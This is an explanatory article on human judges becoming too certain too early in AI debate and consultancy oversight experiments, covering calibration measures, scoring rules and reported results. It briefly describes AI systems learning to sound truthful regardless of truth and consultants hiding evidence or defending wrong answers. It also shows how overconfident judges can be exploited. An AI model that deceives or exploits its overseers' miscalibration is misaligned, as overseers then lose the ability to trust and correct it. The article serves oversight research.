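# Premature certainty in human overseers during extended deliberation

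## What does it mean for an overseer to be certain too early?

Premature certainty is confidence close to 0% or 100% that a person reaches before the evidence they have seen supports it. In AI oversight, overseers (also called judges) give verdicts on an AI system's output that help to train, score or approve the system. They often see the evidence in pieces, over the rounds of an argument or the hours of a fact-check, so they can settle on an answer well before they have seen all of it.

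For example, a judge has to answer a question about a short story she has not read. Two AI systems that have the text argue for opposite answers, and each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge enters 97% confidence in the second answer and ends the debate before the first system can reply.

Something very like this happened in a study by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, in which people at New York University judged debates about old science fiction stories. In one debate, the language model GPT-4 argued both sides, and the judge went from 50% to 99% confidence on the opening statements alone, then ended the session. The question was why the women of Venus were so taken with Earthmen, and one side had quoted a Venusian woman complaining that her own men were too busy with war. The judge was right and the quote was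 good evidence, but it is much less clear that it justified 99% confidence before the other side had answered it.

### Who overseers are and what their judgments are for

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgment at every stage of the training pipeline: people curate the data that AI systems learn from, state preferences between outputs, audit finished systems and monitor them while they work. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the AI system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the system learns to sound truthful whether or not its outputs are true. The oversight signal is the judgment that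 people record, which may be a label, a ranking, a score or a probability.

Confidence is often part of that signal. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour. Raters also marked their confidence on a five-point scale, with "completely confident" at the top. Some of the rules the researchers then tried used this confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Under such a rule, a rater who is completely confident without good reason can cause a correct AI answer to be rejected.

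Many experiments record an opinion more than once. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recorded probabilities before and after a conversation with a language model, and Michael and colleagues recorded one on every turn. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim (a credence of 0.97 in one of two answers leaves 0.03 for the other), and an interim credence is one reported before all the evidence is in. The philosopher Julia Staffel distinguishes terminal attitudes, which a person forms as the conclusion of their reasoning, from transitional ones, which they hold provisionally along the way. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, she argues that a credence can be either, whereas outright belief is appropriate only as a terminal attitude. So a credence of 0.8 can be the right response to half the evidence, but it becomes a problem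 when the judge treats it as the conclusion.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who hears each side answer the other gets closer to the truth. In the New York version, the judge states a credence on each turn, then either accepts a small penalty for another round or ends the session. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating only before and after the debate. They fixed its length at three turns a side, so a judge who became too sure could not end the debate early.

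In consultancy, a single expert argues with no opponent for an answer that the experimenters assign. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge has to work out whether it is by asking the expert questions. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single, possibly dishonest system faces a person who cannot check what it leaves out.

In open consultancy, the AI system picks the answer it prefers and presents it to the judge with reasons. Fabien Roger introduced the term in 2024 for a training method in which the judge's stated probability becomes the system's reward, so an unwarranted 97% directly affects training. Recchia and colleagues also use the term for set-ups without the training step. Open consultancy still lacks a critic, but the system doesn't have to defend a falsehood, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats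 it as the cleaner baseline for debate.

### Being sure, stopping, and not budging

An overseer can report an extreme credence (at most 5% or at least 95%, unless a study sets another threshold), end the inquiry, or fail to revise when new evidence comes. People treat these three behaviors as the same thing because they so often occur together, but the New York transcripts contain cases in which they do not all occur together.

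One judge was questioning a GPT-4 consultant about why a man never leaves his apartment building. Partway through, the judge dropped to 1% on the consultant's answer, went back to 50% on the next turn, asked several more questions and finished at 80% in its favour. So here was an extreme credence with no closure and no stubbornness. The 99% had been on the correct answer, too, and the final verdict was wrong. (It may never have been a sincere 99%. Earlier in the session the judge had threatened to vote against the consultant unless it produced fresh evidence, and only the last number counted towards the judge's score.)

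Another judge ended a debate between humans after one round at only 70%, remarking that they would not normally switch so early but expected no follow-up. That verdict was wrong as well. Michael and colleagues print the transcript as an example of a "highly confident" judgment, which seems to me-

rit a milder description at 70%. What went wrong was the stopping.

An overseer can fail to revise a judgment without being extremely confident or having stopped listening. For example, a judge might report 70% after the first round, see the other side produce a quotation that refutes the argument behind that estimate, and report 70% again.

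*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a case in which doctors were both stubborn and certain while evidence was still coming in. They provisionally diagnosed brain vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, in a 44-year-old man with headaches. He felt better on steroids, but repeated scans showed the lesions growing. Over the following months, the doctors came to think of the diagnosis as certain and recorded it that way in his chart. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour.

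Doctors call this family of errors premature closure, but they use the term loosely. *The fallacy of a single diagnosis* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 2023) uses it to mean accepting a diagnosis before anyone has confirmed it and explored the alternatives. *Without question* (Liebowitz, 2022) applies it, along with anchoring, to clinicians who rely on a first diagnosis despite later information against it, which is really a failure to revise. The loose usage may come partly from how people build diagnostic tools. According to *Avoiding premature closure in sequential diagnosis*, many programs stop testing once the leading hypothesis reaches an arbitrary probability, so high credence is itself their stopping rule.

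In a narrower usage, premature certainty is an extreme credence that the evidence seen so far does not support. Premature closure is ending the search for evidence before the search has been adequate, whatever the credence. The judge who stopped at 70% shows premature closure without premature certainty.

Stopping while still in doubt can be sensible, though. In one New York consultancy, the judge stopped at 60% after eleven speeches, noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence. The essay *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty* explains why, using a choice about medical school as its example. Another year's thought may be worthwhile if it would typically move a credence of 0.6 by 0.2, but probably isn't if it would move a credence of 0.58 by only 0.05.

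### Early is not the same as wrong

In another debate, a judge was 75% confident when one side stopped arguing and asked the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. The judge jumped to 99%, complaining that the debate had taken too long and that the emojis were annoying, "even if B's the honest debater". The answer was correct, but the certainty was premature. Impatience is not evidence about the story, and the missing argument was some evidence but hardly enough to justify the jump.

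Another judge's confidence in one answer went from 65% to 25% to 67% over three rounds, and the judge admitted to not knowing whom to believe. After a fourth round, the judge jumped to 99% because the proof for that answer was "better", but this time the answer was wrong. The two jumps look much alike, and we can't infer much from the outcomes about which was less reasonable.

A single mistake at 95% confidence is weak evidence that an overseer was too certain. An overseer who reports 95% on excellent grounds will still be wrong one time in twenty, so 200 such judgments should contain about ten errors, and all ten could occur without any lapse in reasoning. Showing that the overseer was too certain takes either many judgments or an independent estimate of how strongly the evidence supported them.

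### Putting numbers on confidence

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), show more clearly than percentages how much evidence an extreme credence needs, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. In base 2, a credence of 50% has log-odds of 0. A piece of evidence four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false adds 2, which raises the credence to 80%. A second, independent piece of the same strength raises it to 94%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% takes evidence worth 3.3, compared with about 0.6 for moving from 50% to 60%. In the Venus debate, the judge's credence moved by 6.6 in one exchange, which amounts to treating the opening statements as 99 times likelier under one answer than under the other.

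How much evidence a judge needs also depends on the judge's starting point. In a debate or an ordinary consultancy, the judge begins near 50% and needs 5.0 bits of evidence to reach 97%. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. A judge who knew that figure could start with 1.6 bits in favour of the model's answer and need only 3.4 more. A judge who reaches 97% on the same evidence can therefore be prematurely certain in one protocol but not in another.

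An overseer is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. The analyst sorts judgments into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgments in its bin. Suppose 60 judgments in one bin average 70% confidence and 65% are right, while 40 in another average 95% confidence and 80% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

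This measure has two weaknesses. A judge who answers 50% to every question has zero error when each question has two equally likely answers, but those judgments don't help anyone choose between the answers. The ten-percentage-point bins that Michael and colleagues used also group 91% with 99.9%, although the two are more than 6 apart in base-2 log-odds.

Scoring rules grade each judgment separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A credence of 0.97 scores 0.0009 if the claim is true and 0.9409 if it is false. The logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the true answer, so higher is better and the maximum is zero. The same credence of 0.97 scores −0.04 if the claim is true and −5.06 if it is false.

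| Credence in the chosen answer | Log-odds (base 2) | Brier score if right / wrong | Logarithmic score if right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 | −1.00 / −1.00 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 0.09 / 0.49 | −0.51 / −1.74 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 0.0025 / 0.9025 | −0.07 / −4.32 |
| 97% | 5.0 | 0.0009 / 0.9409 | −0.04 / −5.06 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 0.0001 / 0.9801 | −0.01 / −6.64 |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' average Brier score worsened from 0.266 before consultancy to 0.335 after it. By the end, they would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

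Both rules are proper, meaning that people expect their best score when they report what they think. Suppose a judge's true credence is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected logarithmic score of 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or −0.72. Reporting 0.97 gives −1.05, which is worse than the −1 from reporting 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting p when one believes q lowers the expected score by the sum, over the possible answers, of q × log₂(q/p), which is zero only when p and q agree. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the probability placed on the true answer, the same judge would expect 0.68 for reporting 0.8 and 0.80 for reporting certainty.

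Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithmic rule and deducted 0.05 for every extra round, which helps explain why judges so often stop deliberating once they feel certain. A judge who is sincerely 97% confident expects a score of −0.19 before deductions. Even perfect knowledge could add only 0.19, less than the 0.20 deducted for four more rounds, so stopping soon looks reasonable to anyone who trusts their own 97%. The judge who stopped at 70% could have gained as much as 0.88.

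## How can one tell that a judgment was more certain than the evidence allowed?

The 99% in the Venus debate looks too high, but showing that it was requires a comparison. An analyst can compare it with the credence that the evidence warranted, the share of judgments made with that much confidence that prove right, or the judge's own later changes of mind.

### Comparing the judge with Bayes' rule

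In the cleanest experiments, the experimenter decides how strong the evidence is. Suppose one bag holds 75% red chips and another holds 25%. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick a bag, then draws chips one at a time, putting each one back. A red chip is three times as likely to come from the first bag as from the second, so by Bayes' rule each red chip multiplies the odds on the first bag by three. A rational judge who starts at 50% goes to 75% after one red chip, 90% after two, 96% after three and just under 99% after four.

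Moving from 50% to 95% requires evidence that favors a claim by 19 to 1, and moving to 99%, as the Venus judge did, requires 99 to 1. Two red chips favor the claim by only 9 to 1, so a judge who reports 99% after seeing them is indisputably too certain. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) used a version of this design to compare people's judgments with Bayes' rule at 16 strengths of evidence.

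The comparison can also show what kind of mistake the judge made. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe faulty updating with two exponents:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Both exponents are 1 for a rational person. Someone with β above 1 overreacts to new evidence, and someone with α above 1 exaggerates what they already believed. Say a judge gives a claim 20% and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The right answer is 50%, but a judge with β = 2 goes to 80% and a judge with α = 2 stays at 20%. The judge who reported 99% after two red chips has a β of about 2.1. That judge's α can't be determined from the report, because the judge started at 50%, where the odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1.

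Overreaction can cause much larger losses than caution. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) defines overreaction as moving to a new credence that lies farther from the old one than Bayes' rule allows. It proves that an adversary who knows how such a person updates can make the person's expected loss as large as the adversary likes. Suppose the evidence warrants 80% and the judge is at 97%. The judge expects to gain 0.67 on average from a bet that wins 1 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false, but the bet actually loses 1.2 on average. The judge would still accept if the adversary multiplied the stakes by a thousand. A person who underreacts may also take a bad bet after one piece of evidence, but their gains from the same offer after other evidence at least cover the loss.

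Bayes' rule is hard to apply to real oversight because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a particular quotation. An analyst could estimate one from past debates. If the side with an unanswered quotation was right in 80 debates out of 100, and the two sides started at even odds, such a quotation has a likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1 and supports 80% confidence. But this estimate treats all unanswered quotations as equally strong, and a judge who has read the particular quotation may have reason to give it more or less weight.

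### Checking extreme credences against the answers

If the correct answers eventually become known, an analyst can collect all the judgments that a person made with 99% confidence and count the errors. This check requires many judgments, because a well-calibrated person would make few errors at that level. Someone who is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 300 judgments in a row without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so even an error-free record of 300 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

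If a judge makes no errors in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A judge who was 99% certain in each of 60 cases, and right every time, could therefore still be wrong one time in twenty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples above 30, warns researchers against concluding that a drug is harmless just because no patient in a trial was harmed. The same caution applies to a judge with a short record and no errors.

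A handful of errors is more informative, but can still fail to reveal mild overconfidence. Suppose an analyst has 100 independent judgments made with 99% confidence and calls the judge overconfident if four or more are wrong. A judge who is right 99% of the time will fail this test only about 2% of the time. A judge who is wrong 5% of the time will fail it about 74% of the time. But a judge who is wrong 2% of the time, twice the stated error rate, will fail it only 14% of the time.

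These figures assume independent judgments. If ten judges read the same misleading passage and all report 99%, their mistakes are closer to one error than to ten. Pooling judges to reach 300 cases can also hide one reckless judge among nine careful ones.

Psychologists regularly find overconfidence on hard sets of questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Part of this effect may come from how researchers select the questions. A judge who has learned from ordinary work that an AI system is right 90% of the time will look overconfident on a set where researchers have arranged for it to be right 75% of the time. That judge's confidence is too high for the test but may be reasonable at work. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Harvey (1997) concludes that some overconfidence remains even when researchers choose their questions fairly.

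A subtler selection problem appears when judges decide for themselves how long to continue. If three of four judges favour the right answer and two of those three stop, accuracy among the judges still deliberating drops from 75% to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why AI models seem to get worse when they reason for longer. In one small model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 percentage points as the length of the reasoning doubled, because easier problems finished first. Among the same attempts followed from one checkpoint to the next, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Anyone comparing judges' 95% confidence in round two with 95% confidence in round five should likewise follow the same debates through both rounds.

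### Counting reversals

A judge's later credences can help show whether an earlier one was too certain, even if nobody ever learns the answer. A rational credence is a martingale, which means the credence a person holds now equals the probability-weighted average of the credences they might hold next. A judge who expects to be at 80% tomorrow should be at 80% today. The credence can still move. For example, a judge at 95% might have a 90% chance of rising to 100% and a 10% chance of falling to 50%, for a weighted average of 95%.

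The judge in that example is as likely to drop to 50% as a rational person can be. A rational judge who starts at a credence of p has at most a (1−p)/(1−q) chance of ever falling to q or lower. For a fall from 95% to 50%, that limit is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. To see why, suppose a rational judge gives 95% to each of 100 claims. About five should be false. Half of the claims that later fall to 50% should be false, so if more than ten fell that far, more than five would be false, and the judge should not have started at 95%.

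| Credence | Odds of evidence needed to reach it from 50% | Error-free judgments needed to show it is deserved | Greatest rational chance of later falling to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 30 | 20% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 60 | 10% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 300 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 3,000 | 0.2% |

Reversals can expose overconfidence with fairly few cases. If rational judges reach 95% in 40 independent debates and keep listening, the chance that eight or more later fall to 50% is less than 5%. The analyst has to start counting from a point fixed in advance, such as the first time each judge reaches 95%, rather than pick out dramatic cases afterwards. The New York judge dropped to 1% on a consultant's answer and returned to 50% on the next turn, which a rational person at 1% would do at most one time in fifty. But the case stands out because it is odd, and the 1% may not have been sincere.

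### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Counting only how often a credence falls to 50% ignores smaller changes. Augenblick and Rabin (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021) found a way to use every change. They measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, and movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence along the way. For a rational person, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever the evidence and however it arrives.

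The proof takes two lines. If a credence goes from p to p′ in one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p−1)(p−p′). The first factor is fixed given p, and the second averages zero because a rational credence is a martingale, so the product also averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole debate. It also holds when judges choose when to stop, provided they base that choice on what they have seen so far.

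Suppose a judge reports 50%, 95%, 60% and 90%. The changes are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, and their squares add up to a movement of 0.415. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, so the excess movement is the difference, 0.255. The jump to 95% contributes nothing to this excess, the fall to 60% adds 0.315, and the climb to 90% subtracts 0.06.

This one record proves nothing about the judge. A rational person drawing two chips from the bags described above will see two of the same colour five times in eight, and will go from 50% to 75% to 90% (or to 25% and then 10%), for an excess of −0.075. The other three times, the colours differ and the person returns to 50%, for an excess of +0.125. The average excess is exactly zero, but no single record has an excess of zero. Augenblick and Rabin prove, however, that when a single record starts at 50% and ends with the person learning the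 answer, a rational person's total movement will exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and the movement of the judge in the example is far below that.

With many records, an analyst can test whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when total movement across the records is at least 3. A rational judge who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer moves by 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes at least about twelve debates. Detecting a modest bias takes far more records. In their simulations of people with a β of 1.2, the test detected the overreaction 10% of the time with 10 records, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100.

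They also tried the test on 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events, adding the true outcome to the end of each record. Movement was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction. Excess movement looked like a personal trait, because forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year generally did so in the second half. Among forecasters who made more assessments than average, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71. The excess can be much larger when people think about their own prospects. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found movement more than five times as large as uncertainty reduction in a US survey of wage expectations. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it.

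A positive average excess means that credences tend to drift back towards 50%, as they would if judges became too sure and later evidence corrected them. But premature certainty can also make the average negative. A judge who goes from 70% to 80% to 90% on no new evidence has a movement of 0.02 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.12, which gives an excess of −0.10. If a sample contains both sorts of judge, their excesses may cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin found this problem in one of their own datasets, where overreaction in the early periods nearly balanced underreaction in the later ones, which is a good reason to calculate the excess separately for each round.

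In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) look for entrenchment more directly. They plot each change of credence against the credence before it and fit a straight line. An upward slope means that high credences tend to go higher and low ones lower. When they asked language models to reason step by step about forecasts, moral and political disputes and paper reviews, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. They haven't tried the method on human judges. It also wouldn't work on the first step of a debate, because all the judges start at 50% and fitting a line requires different starting credences.

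### The judge who jumps and stays put

The movement test has the same problem with the first step, which is serious when testing for premature certainty. If a judge goes from 50% to p and never revises, movement is (p−0.5)². Uncertainty reduction is 0.25 − p(1−p), which also equals (p−0.5)², so the excess is zero for any p. In the Venus debate, both were 0.2401, and the same shift in the judge's confidence would have produced the same values even if the opening statements had been meaningless.

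A judge who stops paying attention also passes this test. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of evidence has the same record as a rational person who never received it. They consider this reasonable, since people do miss things. But an overseer is supposed to read the whole debate, and the test does not detect one who reaches a conclusion early and ignores the rest.

Adding the true answer to the end of the record partly fixes this. The last step then goes from p to 1 or 0, and adds an average of (2p−1) × (p − the share of answers that are right) to the excess. Judges who jump to 99% and are right 80% of the time would show an average excess of 0.98 × 0.19, or about 0.19. But for a judge who makes a single jump, this is just a calibration check multiplied by a constant, so the analyst again needs to know the true answers to enough questions.

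The movement test can detect an error that a calibration check misses. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a person who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence and reports whatever it supports. This person is well calibrated, because claims they put at 75% are true 75% of the time. But they keep swinging back and forth without learning anything, so their excess movement is very large.

### Random error

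People don't report the same number every time they hold the same opinion, and this alone can make a good judge look overconfident. Suppose a judge faces 100 questions on which the evidence warrants 80% and another 100 on which it warrants 95%. The judge reads the evidence perfectly but carelessly enters the other number on a quarter of each set. The judge has then reported 95% a hundred times and been right about 91 times, which looks like overconfidence. But if an analyst groups the questions by the strength of the evidence instead, the judge looks too cautious, because the average report on the questions that warrant 95% is 91%.

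Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error in this way to explain why two branches of psychology had reached contradictory conclusions. Researchers who gave people evidence of known strength had mostly found underconfidence, while those who sorted answers by stated confidence had mostly found overconfidence. Harvey objects that this explanation changes the meaning of overconfidence, a term psychologists introduced to describe a flaw in how people think. Under either explanation, people who rely on judgments stated with 95% confidence are misled if only 91% of them are right. But the remedy depends on the cause, because asking the judge again and averaging the answers reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge who really believes 95%.

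Noise also inflates excess movement. If random errors in the reports have variance σ², each step adds 2σ² on average. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, small errors have little effect. When 95% of the reports from a person whose actual belief is 50% fall between 40% and 60%, measured movement is about 8% too high. To explain the forecasters' 20%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points near the middle of the scale, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. They add that if a person's actual opinion changes that much at random, those changes are themselves irrational and an analyst shouldn't subtract them.

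Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, subtract the noise. An accidentally high report produces a rise followed by a fall, so noise makes successive changes tend to go in opposite directions, and they estimate σ² from the strength of that pattern. They checked the method on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly but reported its credences with errors. The agent's average excess was 0.024 per step before the correction and indistinguishable from zero after it. With human judges, though, the correction could also remove evidence of premature certainty, because a judge who leaps to 95% and comes back down on the next turn produces the same rise and fall as a typing error. It would be safer to measure the noise by asking some judges to repeat a report before they see anything new.

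### The ends of the scale

Someone who rounds to the nearest five points will report 100% for any probability from 97.5% up, and so can be wrong one time in forty without having been overconfident, even though a report of 100% strictly allows no errors. The logarithmic score for such a mistake is minus infinity, which would outweigh every other judgment in the study. Rounding is less of a problem for the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin found that rounding to the nearest five points changed measured movement by about 5% at most, sometimes up and sometimes down.

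Interfaces that accept only probabilities from 1% to 99% avoid the infinite scores but distort recorded changes near those limits. Suppose a judge is truly at 99%, with ten chances in eleven of moving to 99.9% and one of dropping to 90%. The expected probability is still 99%, as it should be. But the interface records 99.9% as 99%, so the recorded average is 98.2%. The judge appears to become less certain on average only because the interface can't record the increases.

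Many studies don't collect probabilities. Shi and colleagues gave their raters a five-point scale, on which "completely confident" might mean 90% to one person and 99.9% to another, so there is no stated probability to compare with the error rate. Other studies ask the judge to choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. Someone who is guessing should answer 50% and can only err upwards, so any random error in their ratings will look like overconfidence.

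For ratings like these, researchers can measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. They first calculate d′, which measures how well the person tells true claims from false ones. It equals z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.68. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would account for the judge's confidence ratings if the judge had based them on all the information used for the answers. If the judge's meta-d′ is only 0.84, half of their d′, the judge left out much of that information when rating confidence.

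Meta-d′ complements calibration but can't replace it. A judge who gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated but has a meta-d′ of zero. A judge who says 99% when right and 95% when wrong is far too confident about the mistakes, yet an analyst who knew the pattern could use the ratings to identify every one.

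## How often do judges of AI debates become too sure?

In three of four experiments, human judges who felt nearly certain were right less often than their confidence implied. The clearest figure comes from the New York debates, in which people stood in for future AI systems. Of the judgments made there with at least 95% confidence, 12% were wrong, when no more than 5% should have been. None of the four experiments measured how often judges became nearly certain before the evidence justified it.

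### The four experiments

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each judge chose between the correct answer to a question about a story and the wrong answer that earlier readers had chosen as the best decoy. The debaters could each quote up to 250 characters per round, so a judge who stopped after one round had seen at most about 2% of a typical story. The conditions favoured good calibration. As judges entered a credence, the screen showed the score they would get if either answer proved right. Judges learned the correct answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score.

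*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, but with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts and a copy of it chose the most persuasive. The judges were 21 paid annotators, selected from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their answers well. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test. Every session lasted three rounds. Some judges read a finished transcript and others questioned the debaters between rounds, but this made no difference to accuracy.

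The two later experiments used real-world claims, on which judges might already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 Americans judged 121 claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In their experiment, 92 participants judged one debate each, 80 judged one consultancy each, and another 89 read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject.

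| Experiment | Who argued | Who decided when to stop | When judges gave their confidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People or GPT-4 | The judge | Every turn | Probability |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The researchers | With the final answer | Probability from 5% to 95% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | The researchers | Before and after | Rating from 0 to 100 |
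| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The researchers | Before and after | Rating from 0 to 100 |

### What happens near the top of the scale

Michael and colleagues found that judges were overconfident when they were 90% to 100% sure. This was true in all four settings, whether people or GPT-4 argued and whether or not there was an opponent. In the debates between people, the most confident judgments were correct 88% of the time, only slightly more often than judgments overall (84%).

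Whether bad luck could explain the 88% accuracy depends on how many judgments reached 95% confidence. If 100 did, then 12 were wrong, and judges who are right 95% of the time would get at least that many wrong less than 1% of the time. If only 50 did, the chance of a result this bad is about 4%. Many of those judgments were presumably at 98% or 99%, which makes luck an even weaker explanation.

Faulty questions are a better excuse, and they account for a good part of the gap. The debaters, who had read the stories, rated the official answer as arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues therefore estimate that even a perfect reader would have agreed with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. This doesn't excuse the judges completely, because they knew that question writers made mistakes. Their job was to guess which answer the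 question writer had marked as correct, so a judge who entered 99% was claiming to be sure of the answer key as well as the story.

Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments that people made after reading a debate and compared the accuracy of all the judgments with that of the confident ones. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% for judgments with a confidence rating of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a rating of at least 85. So a quarter of the most confident judgments were wrong, and raising the cutoff from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point. The group with ratings of at least 85 made up 27.6% of the pool, or at most about 90 people, so the 75.0% has a margin of error of at least nine points either way.

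The ratings are also hard to compare with accuracy, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". If 85 means an 85% chance of being right, these judges were at least ten points too sure. But a judge who is guessing between two statements has a 50% chance of being right and might reasonably enter 0. In that case, 85 means 92.5%, and the judges were at least 17 points too sure. The answer key may also contain errors, since no experts in the ten subjects checked it.

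In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, and most of all when their ratings were above 80.

### Judges who were not sure enough

Khan and colleagues found that their judges were right in 88% of debates and tended to be underconfident. Judges who read finished debates gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. By subtraction, about 77% of the remaining answers must have been right, although the judges' confidence in each was below 75%.

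Part of this result may come from the scale, which stopped at 95%. A judge who feels 99% sure and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but looks perfectly calibrated if 95% is the highest number they can give. So the result is weak evidence about extreme credences. But the limit can't explain the underconfidence at lower credences.

Unlike the New York judges, these judges had passed a selection test and practised on seven earlier batches of questions. They also had to sit through all three rounds, so nobody could give a verdict after only the opening statements. In a survey partway through the project, none of the 16 judges who replied said that they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. People aren't very reliable at reporting when they made up their minds, but the answers suggest that the group wanted more evidence rather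 than less. The experiment can't separate the possible effects of the fixed length, the selection and the practice.

In debates between people, the New York judges were also underconfident when their confidence was below 90%, but they were overconfident at the top of the scale. Telling such judges to be less confident across the board would correct their overconfidence at the top but worsen their underconfidence lower down.

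Averages may also hide large differences between judges. The two best judges in New York were right in all 36 human debates they judged, while accuracy in the other 118 was about 80%. If those two were often very confident, as their accuracy would justify, the remaining judges must have been right less than 88% of the time when they reported 95% confidence or more. Khan and colleagues found that their judges differed less in accuracy and calibration when judging debates than when judging consultancies, and differed most when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer.

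### More confidence from a single adviser

Consultancy seems to make people surer without making them better informed. In the starkest example, from Carro and colleagues, judges' average confidence rating rose from 57 to 73 after they questioned a consultant, while their accuracy slipped from 51% to 49%. Debate raised the average rating by less, from 58 to 68, and raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. If the ratings are read as percentages, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 points to 10 with debate and grew from 6 to 25 with consultancy.

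The worst group was judges who started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After a consultancy, they were right about the specific claim only 34% of the time, and their average rating was 74.

The COVID-19 judges followed a similar pattern, with their Brier score improving from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate but worsening over a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who started with the wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose by an average of 20 points in consultancy, twice as much as in debate.

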